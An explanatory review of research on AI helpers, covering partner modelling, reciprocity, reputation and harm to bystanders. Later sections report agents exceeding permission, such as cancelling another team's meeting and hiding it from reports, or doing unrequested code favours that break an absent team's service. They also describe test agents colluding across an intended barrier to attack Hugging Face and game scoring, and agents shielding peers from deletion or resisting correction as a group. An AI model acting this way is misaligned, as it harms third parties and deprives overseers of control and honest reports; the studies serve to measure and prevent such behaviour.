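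Fictitious Co-Play varies its partners' habits and skill but not their goals. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), gives each partner a hidden reward function while the agent in training pursues the task reward. The paper proves that hidden rewards can describe any partner that doesn't adapt, in the sense that some reward makes the partner's fixed policy a best response. This guarantee is weak, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy a best response. The set of rewards a designer chooses may still not cover the partners a helper will meet.

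Designers can also vary partners' behaviour without training a whole population of them. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) trains a robot in simulation to take objects from a partner. Hidden rules, including a delay before the partner starts, affect how the partner's decisions become hand movements. These rules let one partner behave like many, and the robot has to respond to what the hand does.

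How often each partner appears in training matters too. Suppose two helpers work with cautious and bold partners, and the best possible score is 10 with a cautious partner and 5 with a bold one.

| | Cautious partner | Bold partner | Average | Lowest score | Largest shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Helper B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A helper trained on an even mix of partners may not be the best choice if most real partners are bold. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) therefore shift the mix during training towards the partners with which the helper does worst. The training partners differ in how much they value other agents' rewards and how much they dislike losses. In theory, the resulting helper does at least as well on any other mix of these partners as on the worst one.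 In tests that included a cooking task, it was more robust than helpers trained by self-play or on an even mix.

A designer has to decide what "worst" means. The lowest score is the natural measure when failure is unacceptable, and B does better on it. But if one partner is so incompetent that every helper scores zero with it, training could concentrate on that partner and achieve nothing. Measuring how far a helper falls short of the best possible score with each partner avoids this problem, and A does better on that measure.

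### Memory of the partner

A helper that reacts only to the present state can't tell a slow partner from a fast one that has just paused. Mon-Williams and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In Overcooked, their agent could decide whether its partner prepared ingredients or served soup. During training, partners waited 1 to 9 steps between actions, with a separate speed for each job. The test partners had new combinations of speeds, some outside that range.

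The agent received only the shared reward for soup, with no instruction to model its partner. It still did better with new partners than both an agent without memory and one trained with a single partner. The researchers could also read the partner's speeds from the network's memory, but much less accurately when the agent could not control who did which job and so had less use for the information. To get a helper to learn what its partners want, a designer should therefore train it on tasks where the right help depends on the partner.

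In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) extended the memory to earlier episodes. They trained 36 partners with different hidden rewards, each alongside a second agent that learned to respond to it as well as possible. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learned to predict the second agent's actions from a record of five episodes. In testing, it started with an empty record and played 50 episodes with each of 10 held-out partners, or 15 in the kitchen with several recipes. The table shows the average return.

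| Kitchen | CooT | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Imitation without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 108.8 |
| Bothway coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 99.0 |
| Coordination ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 26.2 |
| Coordination ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 |
| Counter circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 |

About three quarters of CooT's lead over Hidden-Utility Self-Play comes from the second kitchen. Imitation without memory did nearly as well as CooT in that kitchen, so memory explains little of the lead there. The evidence that memory helps is stronger in the kitchen with several recipes, where imitation with a memory of only the current episode scored 22.0, less than half of CooT's score.

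CooT also recovered within one to six episodes when the researchers switched its partner without warning. It played worse when its record was longer than five episodes, probably because the oldest episodes no longer matched how the pair was playing. Of 36 people who played with four different agents, half chose CooT as the best.

These scores count soups delivered, which is the shared task reward. They don't include the partners' hidden rewards, although one partner disliked picking up dishes and another liked standing still. CooT can therefore work around a partner's preferences, but nobody measured whether it satisfied them. To train a helper that satisfies them, a designer could have the second agents maximise the partner's hidden reward instead of the shared task reward. The helper would also have to work without the task rewards in CooT's record.

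### Practice in many environments

Jha and colleagues still trained their agent through self-play but changed the kitchen each time, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. They tested the agent with new partners in the five standard Overcooked kitchens, which they had left out of its training, and in 100 other new kitchens. In both tests it did better than agents trained in one kitchen, including those from Fictitious Co-Play. Those agents scored zero in all 100 new kitchens, a result that reflects the unfamiliar layouts more than the unfamiliar partners.

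The green squares show that changing the environment can also help an agent work with new partners. After practising with squares in random positions, the agent earned 0.931 of the maximum with new partners on a layout it had never seen, compared with 0.955 for an agent that always responded perfectly. When the squares keep moving, agents can't rely on a convention like "red goes up", so each does better by watching where the other goes.

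In a study with 80 people, the agent trained on many kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than another method trained in the two test kitchens. People still rated it the better partner, and it bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues note that its readiness to adapt can lower the score when a person plays badly. Adapting readily could be an advantage for a helper that doesn't know the goal, because a bad way to make soup may be a good way to do something else. But soup was the goal in every kitchen, so the agent got no practice with new goals.

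### Holding out goals as well as partners

Taylor-Davies and colleagues changed two standard games so that agents could want different things. In one, an agent gets a reward of 1 for going to a corner of the grid that it wants, but only if its partner goes there too. It gets 0.2 for going to the centre alone. So an agent should head for a corner it wants if the chance that its partner will join it is above 0.2. Each agent also sees a noisy signal of what its partner wants.

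Taylor-Davies and colleagues' agent first learned from recordings how to pursue each goal, then learned by reinforcement which goal to choose. In the second game, which involves collecting fruit, also training the agent to predict its partner's actions raised the average return by 5.5 per cent when the signal of the partner's goal was clear, 95.2 per cent when it was very noisy and 142.6 per cent when there was none. Modelling the partner therefore helps most when its goal is hidden. But the researchers trained the agent to pursue its own reward, so it should work alone when its partner wants something different, whereas a helper should assist its partner even then.

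To find out whether unfamiliar behaviour or unfamiliar goals cause a helper to fail, a designer can hold out each separately from training. With 12 styles of behaviour and 12 goals, there are 144 possible partners, which could be divided like this.

| | 9 training goals | 3 new goals |
|---|---|---|
| 9 training styles | 81 partners for training | 27 for testing |
| 3 new styles | 27 for testing | 9 for testing |

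If scores fall only in the right-hand column, the helper can interpret unfamiliar behaviour but relies too heavily on the goals it was trained on. Some new goals differ more from the training goals than others. Wang and colleagues' test partners had hidden rewards built from the same kinds of event as the training rewards, so they were easier to help than partners with a new kind of goal would have been.

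### Recipients that learn

The partners discussed so far mostly have fixed policies. If the recipient is learning, the helper's actions also change what the recipient learns. Stone and colleagues describe a case in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling levers and share the rewards. The teacher knows every lever's average reward. The learner can't use the teacher's best lever, and it always picks the available lever with the highest average reward so far.

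Suppose the teacher's best lever gives a reward of 10. The learner has one lever that gives 3 or 9 with equal probability and another that always gives 4. It has tried each once, got 3 and 4, and now sticks to the second. If the teacher demonstrates the learner's first lever, it loses 4 on average. Half the time the lever gives 9, which raises the average the learner has seen to 6, so the learner switches and gains about 2 per turn. The demonstration therefore gains the learner about 1 per turn on average, and is worthwhile if more than about four turns remain. A helper that can't see the recipient's reward wouldn't know which lever to demonstrate, but it could make untried options easy to try and let the recipient judge them.

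Doing everything for a recipient can also stop it from learning. Suppose a recipient succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time and improves by 10 percentage points with each attempt, up to 90 per cent. Over ten tasks it would average 6.2 successes alone, compared with ten if a helper did every task. If the helper then leaves, the recipient starts practising from 20 per cent. It will have 2.8 fewer successes on later tasks than if it had practised from the start, but it will still be one success ahead overall.

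The result changes if the recipient can no longer learn by then, for example because its designers have frozen its policy. Its success rate stays at 20 per cent, and it averages 0.7 fewer successes per task than a recipient that had practised. After six more tasks, it would have been better off without the helper. A helper trained only on the ten tasks it is present for has no incentive to prevent this, so its training has to include the period after it leaves.

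### A recipient that takes and gives nothing back

A learning recipient may also find that it can exploit the helper. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós et al., 2025) uses a game in which an agent can give up 1 so that another agent gets 3, or keep what it has. Suppose a helper and a recipient both make this choice in each of ten rounds.

| Helper | Recipient | Helper's total | Recipient's total |
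|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives | Always gives | 20 | 20 |
| Always gives | Always keeps | −10 | 30 |
| Gives first, then copies the recipient's last move | Always gives | 20 | 20 |
| Gives first, then copies the recipient's last move | Always keeps | −1 | 3 |

A recipient that learns from its reward will stop giving to the unconditional helper, because that raises its total from 20 to 30. This is the recipient's highest total in the table, so training the helper only on the recipient's reward would not discourage this outcome. The outcome is a problem if the helper's resources matter to its principal or if other agents need them. It also lowers the pair's combined total from 40 to 20.

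The helper that copies the recipient's last move practises reciprocity, so the recipient does better by giving than by keeping. In a game with no fixed end, this holds if the recipient's discount factor is above 1/3. By keeping once, the recipient gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round while restoring cooperation.

A helper that adapts to its partner can be exploited more subtly, through what game theorists call extortion. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If the recipient cooperates 60 per cent of the time after the helper cooperates, and never after the helper defects, a helper that always cooperates gets an average of 0.2 per round and the recipient gets 1.4. A helper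 that always defects gets almost nothing, so one that simply adapts to whatever scores best accepts the 0.2.

Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against a frozen agent that adapted within each game, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two of these extorting agents then trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, though with one of the two learning algorithms some pairs later went back to defecting.

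Agents also learned to cooperate without these separate stages if they played half their games against another learning agent and half against random fixed strategies. They had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced. If the researchers told them which kind it was, or left out the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting. These agents were all self-interested, so the result shows that a varied population can lead to cooperation, but not that it produces helpers.

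### What reciprocity requires

Copying a partner's last move is a crude rule because one mistake can set off a series of retaliations. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that weighs its partner's payoff by its belief that the partner is also a Reciprocator. In the giving game, it gives when three times that belief is more than 1, so the belief must be above 1/3. The belief starts at 0.5, with the remaining probability split equally between a selfish type and an altruistic type.

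Suppose agents do the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time. If the partner keeps in the first round, the belief falls to 0.09 and the Reciprocator stops giving. If the partner gives first and then keeps, the belief rises to 0.66 and falls back to 0.5, so the Reciprocator treats the lapse as a probable mistake and continues giving. In simulated evolution, Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times, but selfish agents won when pairs met fewer times.

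In the simulations in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), inferring a partner's cooperativeness raised cooperation only slightly. The weight an agent gave to its partner's payoff had a much larger effect.

To reciprocate, a helper has to recognise its partner, observe what it does and expect to meet it again. It should also know why the partner held back. A Reciprocator that withholds help because it distrusts its partner looks like a selfish agent, so each agent has to estimate what the other believes about it. The Reciprocator also knows how much reward each action takes from the actor and gives to its partner, but a helper that can't see its partner's reward does not. That helper can tell from its own reward whether it received a favour, but not how much reward its partner gave up to do it. It may therefore be unable to tell whether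 a recipient that won't hold a door is selfish or in a hurry.

Reciprocity is also a poor rule for an assistant, since a recipient with nothing to offer would get no help. Reciprocity suits agents that work for different principals and can help each other.

### What reputation requires

Agents that rarely meet twice can still respond to how a partner treated others. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 500 learning agents that met at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each could see whether its partner's reputation was good or bad. After every meeting, a central system updated the reputations according to one of several norms. The table shows the reputation an agent earned under each norm.

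| Norm | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner | Cooperation lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Yes |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Yes |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | No |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | No |

Both norms that worked let an agent refuse a bad partner without damaging its own reputation, while the other two made an agent that refused a cheat look like a cheat itself. A good norm therefore needs a record of whom an agent refused, as well as how often.

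Observers also have to agree on what happened. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, cooperation survived even when more than 20 per cent of actions were accidents, as long as enough actions were public. It broke down once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions, because they then formed conflicting opinions of the same agent. Chiva Gil assumed perfect observation and plans to replace the central system with gossip, which may be mistaken or dishonest. Hidden rewards would also cause disagreement, since an observer who doesn't know what the recipient wanted can't be sure an action helped it.

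## Helping one agent without harming others

A helper can serve its recipient well and still harm bystanders, the agents it can affect but isn't meant to serve. Suppose an assistant books meeting rooms for a manager, and four rooms are free at ten o'clock. If it doesn't know what the manager will want, it can keep the most options open by reserving all four. The manager then has five options (any of the four rooms or no meeting), which is 2.32 bits of empowerment, while a colleague who also needs a room has only the option of no meeting, which is 0 bits. An assistant that knew the manager wanted the smallest room would book it and leave the other three.

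The colleague loses out because rooms are scarce. On a grid, space is often scarce, and a helper standing in a narrow passage blocks everyone else. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper blocked its own recipient at the dead end until they lengthened its horizon. A longer horizon would not protect a bystander, because the bystander's choices are not part of the helper's reward.

### Taking a resource that is in use

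*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what language model agents do when something else is already using the resource they need. Each of the 268 cases starts with a running task that holds a resource such as disk space, a graphics processor or a room booking. The agent then receives a new task that needs the same resource. It is technically able to stop the running task, but nobody has told it whose task that is or given it permission to interfere. Xie and colleagues think the agent should look for a way to complete the new task without interfering with the running one and, if there is none, explain the conflict and let the user decide.

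They tested 17 models in 30 combinations of model and agent software. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its own task but the other task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max. In one run, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight and invite some clients. It cancelled another team's regular meeting to get the room, then reported only that the client meeting was booked.

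Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5 per cent of those. Telling them to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful takeovers by only about 6 percentage points. In 31.9 per cent of the deliberate takeovers that Xie and colleagues checked, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it, so the user might never learn that someone else had lost their work.

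Every case contained a conflict by design, and Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Measuring what the bystander loses

Xie and colleagues could tell that a bystander's task had failed because they had set the task themselves. A helper's designer often won't know what bystanders are trying to do. Yang and colleagues therefore measure a bystander's loss by its effective empowerment, the information its actions carry about what happens next. They add this up over an episode, with later steps discounted, and compare the total under the trained helper with the total under a reference helper:

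loss = bystander's total with the reference helper − bystander's total with the trained helper.

If the loss is positive, the trained helper has disempowered the bystander. The recipient and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so any difference comes from the helper.

The result depends heavily on the reference. Suppose a box traps a bystander in a corner. The bystander has no influence there, but would have 2 bits of influence per step if it were free. The trained helper is busy elsewhere and never touches the box. Over ten steps, ignoring discounting, the helper's effect on the bystander could be any of the following.

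| Reference helper | Bystander's total with the reference | Loss attributed to the trained helper |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Moves boxes at random and happens to free the bystander after five steps | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Frees the bystander at once | 20 bits | 20 bits |

If harm is measured against a helper that stands still, a failure to rescue counts as harmless. Yang and colleagues instead used a helper that acts at random as the reference, so a trained helper can count as harmful for failing to do something useful that the random one would have done by accident. This reference can also hide harm. If the random helper often gets in the bystander's way, a trained helper that does so slightly less will appear harmless.

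Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the recipient's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with the reference. Under the theorem, the bystander loses empowerment overall if the helper takes such actions so much more often than the reference would that the resulting losses exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. Suppose the helper has ten opportunities to take a trade-off action and takes six, where the reference would take two. If each of the four extra actions lowers the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits, and its gains elsewhere are at most 1.5 bits, it loses at least 4 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits overall.

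This does little more than add up the long-run losses from each action, and the sum is reliable only if each action does separate damage. If four actions in a row all lead towards one closed door, the sum counts the same door four times. In practice, the theorem implies that a layout with opportunities for harm leads to harm only if the helper takes them.

### Disempower-Grid

To find out how often helpers take such opportunities, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The recipient and the bystander each walk to a goal, score a point and get a new goal. The researchers generated 400 layouts of five by five cells, 100 for each of four levels of helper ability. For each layout, they trained one helper to maximise the recipient's empowerment and another to help the recipient reach its current goal. Neither helper's reward included the bystander.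 The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the helper disempowered the bystander.

| What the helper can do | Maximising empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without taking up space itself | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates run from 27 to 96 per cent, but they include even tiny losses. Estimation error alone would produce a loss in about half the layouts for a helper with no average effect on the bystander. The rates between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore weak evidence of harm, and only the 96 per cent rate is clear evidence. The rates of 27 and 31 per cent suggest that those helpers usually left the bystander with at least as much influence as a random helper did.

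The layouts are also atypical. The generator starts the recipient where boxes can trap it and tries to keep the other boxes out of the bystander's way, so there is usually useful work for the helper to do and something for the bystander to lose.

The gap in the last row is the most informative result. According to the appendix, the "goal inference" helper could see the recipient's goal, so wrong guesses about the goal don't explain its high rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the recipient's way, and that freezing the bystander removed it. The other helper estimated the recipient's empowerment by simulating a few steps in which the bystander moves at random. Its estimate already allowed for those movements, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

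Nobody has tested this explanation, and the choice of reference may account for part of the gap. A random helper that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the bystander's total with the reference and makes a trained helper look better. This could help explain why the empowerment helper's rate was only 27 per cent. It makes the goal-directed helper's 96 per cent more striking, because that helper did worse than one that froze the bystander at random.

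In the meeting-room example, knowing the goal protected the colleague because the assistant had no reason to hoard rooms. On the grid, the bystander could be an obstacle to the goal, so a helper that knew the goal had a reason to remove the bystander. The difference between the two objectives was significant only for helpers that could move any box. Helpers that had to walk up to a box did about equally badly with either objective.

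### How the helpers got in the way

Yang and colleagues looked closely at the layouts with the largest losses and found a different mechanism at each level of ability.

- **Standing on the goal.** A helper that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened when it was maximising the recipient's empowerment but not when it was pursuing the recipient's goal.
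- **Narrowing a passage.** A helper that could also pull moved boxes from the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap, then stood in the gap until the recipient came that way. It did not learn this in every training run.
- **Leaving the bystander trapped.** In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The helper left the box there because the recipient's goal never appeared in that corner.
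- **Freezing.** The helper froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the recipient.

The trapped bystander lost nothing it had at the start, so this case counts as harm only because a random helper would sometimes have moved the box. Freezing is harmful by almost any standard. A designer could prevent freezing by not giving the helper that power, but a helper must be able to move and push boxes to be of any use.

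### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to reward the helper for the bystander's empowerment as well as the recipient's. With four rooms to divide between the manager and the colleague, an assistant that maximises the sum of their empowerment gives each two. Each then has three options, or 1.58 bits, for a total of 3.17. The manager has 0.74 bits less than with all four rooms. If the colleague's empowerment counts half as much as the manager's, the manager gets three rooms, and if it counts less than about a third as much, the manager gets all four.

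Yang and colleagues tested the equal-weight version on 110 new layouts in which agents needed a key to enter their goal. The ordinary empowerment helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the recipient earned significantly less.

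The loss to the recipient is to be expected, because equal weights reward the helper as much for helping the bystander as for helping the recipient. Yang and colleagues tested only equal weights, so a smaller weight on the bystander might protect it with less loss to the recipient. They note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour, and that with many bystanders the helper would need to know what actions each of them can take.

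### Penalties on side effects

Earlier research tried to limit the harm an agent does without modelling other agents. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) scores how easily an agent can reach each state from its current one. If the fastest route takes N steps, reachability is γ^N. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, one ten steps away scores 0.35, and one the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty is proportional to the average fall in reachability compared with a baseline. If a robot breaks a vase, the reachability of every state with the vase intact drops to zero, so the penalty is large.

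The baseline raises the same problem as Yang and colleagues' reference helper. It can be the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, or the one that would exist if it had done nothing on the current step. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other agents made. A helper might then put back an apple that its recipient had just picked up.

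*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes two related methods. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its own ability to earn other rewards, which the designer can pick at random. The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to complete tasks it might receive later.

All three methods measure what the acting agent can still do. They discourage permanent damage even when nobody is nearby to be harmed, but they can miss harm that falls only on others. For example, a helper standing on a bystander's goal can step off at any time, so its own abilities are almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues add that a state can remain reachable even when the bystander can no longer influence whether it is reached. If a lift ignores its buttons and stops at every floor in turn, a passenger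 can still get to any floor, but pressing a button has no effect.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has an agent consider others by estimating how it would fare in their place. The agent doesn't need to know their reward functions, but the method assumes that they want at least some of the same things it does. If they don't, the agent can harm them without recognizing it, as when a robot that never sits down takes away all the chairs.

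### Rewards that count other agents' prospects

Alamdari and colleagues reward an agent directly for how well others can expect to do. In their basic version, the agent finishes its task before the others start. When it finishes in state s′, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γ α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′).

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the reward another agent could expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent cares about itself and about the others.

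A second version lets the agents act at the same time and uses probabilities over their reward functions instead. Alamdari and colleagues tried it on a grid where two agents each need the only key to a factory. With α₁ = 1, the outcome depends on α₂ as follows.

| Weight on the other agent | What the caring agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
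| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it is worthwhile at any weight above 1/90. Letting the other go first moves 8 points from the caring agent to the other, which is worthwhile only if the caring agent weights the other's reward above its own. In this game, a very small weight prevents nearly all the harm. A helper on Disempower-Grid may have fewer opportunities to prevent so much harm for so small a loss of reward, but the result is a good reason to try weights well below 1.

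Too much concern for one bystander can hurt another. In one example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

Alamdari and colleagues also describe a reward that falls when others end up worse off than they were at the start but doesn't rise when they end up better off. This could suit a helper with one recipient, since it would give the helper a reason to avoid harming bystanders but not to help them. In one example, the agents want to play with a doll, and an agent with this reward leaves the doll where it is because moving it closer to most of them would take it further from one.

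The approach has drawbacks. In the basic version, the agent counts others' prospects only once it finishes, so it may avoid finishing if those prospects are bad. Rewards may also be on different scales, so an agent that loses 100 points for a short delay will outweigh one that loses 1 point, even if the delay matters equally to both. Above all, Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain realistic probabilities for what other agents want. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) later linked the idea to building AI that respects people with different values.

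| Method | What it must know about other agents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation, future tasks | Nothing about what they want | Harm that leaves the helper's own abilities intact |
| Empathic Q-learning | Their situation | Harm to anything the helper has no use for |
| Counting others' expected reward | Probabilities for their value or reward functions | Harm that those probabilities leave out |
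| Joint empowerment | The actions open to them | Whether they can get what they want |

### Favours that hurt a third team

Language model agents can also harm bystanders by helping each other when nobody has asked them to. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks in the same code repository. Each agent could edit only its own files and was instructed to ask a reviewer for any other change. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer became unavailable. One agent then needed a change to one of the other's files, which the second agent could make as a favour. The second agent had no instruction to help and got no reward for helping.

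Across four models, the owner did the favour in 46.9 per cent of tasks. In about half of these cases, its colleague had asked only the reviewer, and the owner volunteered.

In some tasks, the most obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent third team. A safe way to make the change always existed, but 43.7 per cent of the favours on these tasks harmed the absent team. Unlike in the conflicts over scarce resources, everyone's needs were compatible. The agents did not know about the harm by default, and their rewards did not include it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4 per cent of its favours on these tasks, while the other three models did harm in 25 to 75.2 per cent of theirs.

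Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies with GPT-6 Luna on tasks that all contained traps.

| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Colleague's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 70.5% | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Error report listing the files changed | 82.5% | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Error report identifying the change at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 83.5% |

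Reports about the damage cut the harm by roughly as much as the penalty did, and the agents kept helping. This suggests that many of the harmful favours happened because the agents didn't know the consequences. But even with the most precise report, about one favour in five was still harmful.

Rules about helping worked only when they applied to the helper. On a mix of safe tasks and traps, telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks, but the share that did harm stayed at about 44 per cent. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours completely, but it also left the colleague unable to complete any tasks while the reviewer was away. As a compromise, Choudhury and colleagues propose allowing a favour only after a check shows that it will harm nobody else, but they have not tested this.

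The agents helped less when they had fewer turns. With 8 turns per task instead of 15, the owner did favours in 43 per cent of tasks, and with 4 turns it did none. When the researchers explicitly told it to help, the rate with 4 turns rose to 87 per cent, so it had been able to help but had put its own task first.

### Giving up a task for the group

Some agents have gone further and put the group ahead of their own task. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and they worked together to find a way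 to get a passing score anyway.

Part of this work relied on agents running experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Some agents tried to recruit others that had little of their budget left. One volunteer's run ended right after its experiment, and other agents warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another agent still had a large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on. A third tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, and another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". At least one agent decided that the risk to its own task was too great and cancelled its experiment.

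These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because several of the agents believed they had already lost any chance of passing. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, or access to the scorer, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. Helping others was probably a secondary reason for joining. But METR also saw agents share discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and it did not notice any trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

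The agents had no right to give up their tasks. OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do alone, so even harmless help would have spoiled the test. Hugging Face had no part in the test. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

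Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that, in research at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, agents acted to save other agents from deletion. Nobody had told them to, and doing so conflicted with their assigned task.

One possible cause is training models as subagents, which take assignments from a coordinating agent. OpenAI puts some of the blame on this training, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026). A model trained this way may also defer to an agent that has no authority over it. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the message channel were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident doesn't show how easily a group could sway an agent that was doing its task as intended.

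Training agents to hold firmly to their own tasks would make them harder to recruit. Anderson warns that it could also make them more willing to take extreme action against agents in their way, as the three agents rewriting the same program did. Tests of single agents can't show how a group will behave. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can resist human correction as a group even when each one accepts it individually.

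## Testing whether a helper helps

To find out whether a helper helps, a designer has to measure what happens to the recipient and any bystanders, and compare that with what would have happened without the helper.

### An evaluation procedure

1. Choose recipients whose reward functions the designer knows, and keep those functions out of the helper's observations and training reward.
2. Before training starts, set aside some goals and some partners for the final test. Nobody should use them to choose the helper's horizon, discount factor or other settings.
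3. Train the helper several times from different random starting points. Then stop its learning and switch off random exploration.
4. Run each trained helper with every combination of goal and partner, and record the recipient's reward. The helper's own reward is useful only for diagnosing failures.
5. Repeat the same episodes with no helper, a helper that acts at random, a helper that infers the goal, and a supervised baseline.
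6. In all of these runs, record each bystander's reward, or its effective empowerment if its goal is unknown.
7. Report the worst goals as well as the average, with the number of episodes behind each figure.

For the game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained each kind of helper five times, then averaged the results over 500 episodes with learning switched off. On Disempower-Grid, Yang and colleagues plotted reward and empowerment throughout training for both the recipient and the bystander, so readers can check whether a bystander that lost empowerment also lost reward.

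The run with no helper matters because a random helper can get in the way. Suppose the recipient succeeds 80 per cent of the time alone, 50 per cent with a random helper and 70 per cent with the trained one. The trained helper beats the random one by 20 points, but the recipient would do better alone. In the foraging game, where collecting an apple takes two agents, a recipient alone gets nothing, so the random helper is the more useful comparison.

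Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test a helper that infers the recipient's goal. They argue that inverse reinforcement learning needs expert demonstrations, and that the recipient's best behaviour depends on the helper's policy, which doesn't exist yet. This objection is weaker against a helper that updates its beliefs from ordinary behaviour, like the one Du and colleagues tested. A fair comparison includes some trials in which the true goal is missing from that helper's list of possible goals. A helper that can see the goal belongs with the supervised baseline.

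### The share of the supervised gain

Tasks measure success in different units, so it is useful to put results on a common scale. A natural one is the share of the supervised helper's gain over a random helper that the trained helper achieves:

score = (recipient's reward with the trained helper − its reward with the random helper) / (its reward with the supervised helper − its reward with the random helper).

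A score of 0 means the helper does no better than random, and 1 means it does as well as the supervised helper. Scores can be negative, and they can exceed 1 because a supervised helper may not have learned the best policy.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' resource-sharing task counts failures, so the subtraction runs the other way. The failure rate was 0.336 with a random helper, 0.081 with a supervised one and 0.079 with a helper trained on entropic choice:

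(0.336 − 0.079) / (0.336 − 0.081) = 0.257 / 0.255 = 1.01.

The other versions of the choice reward score between 1.00 and 1.04. These differences are small beside the standard deviations, which are about 0.18.

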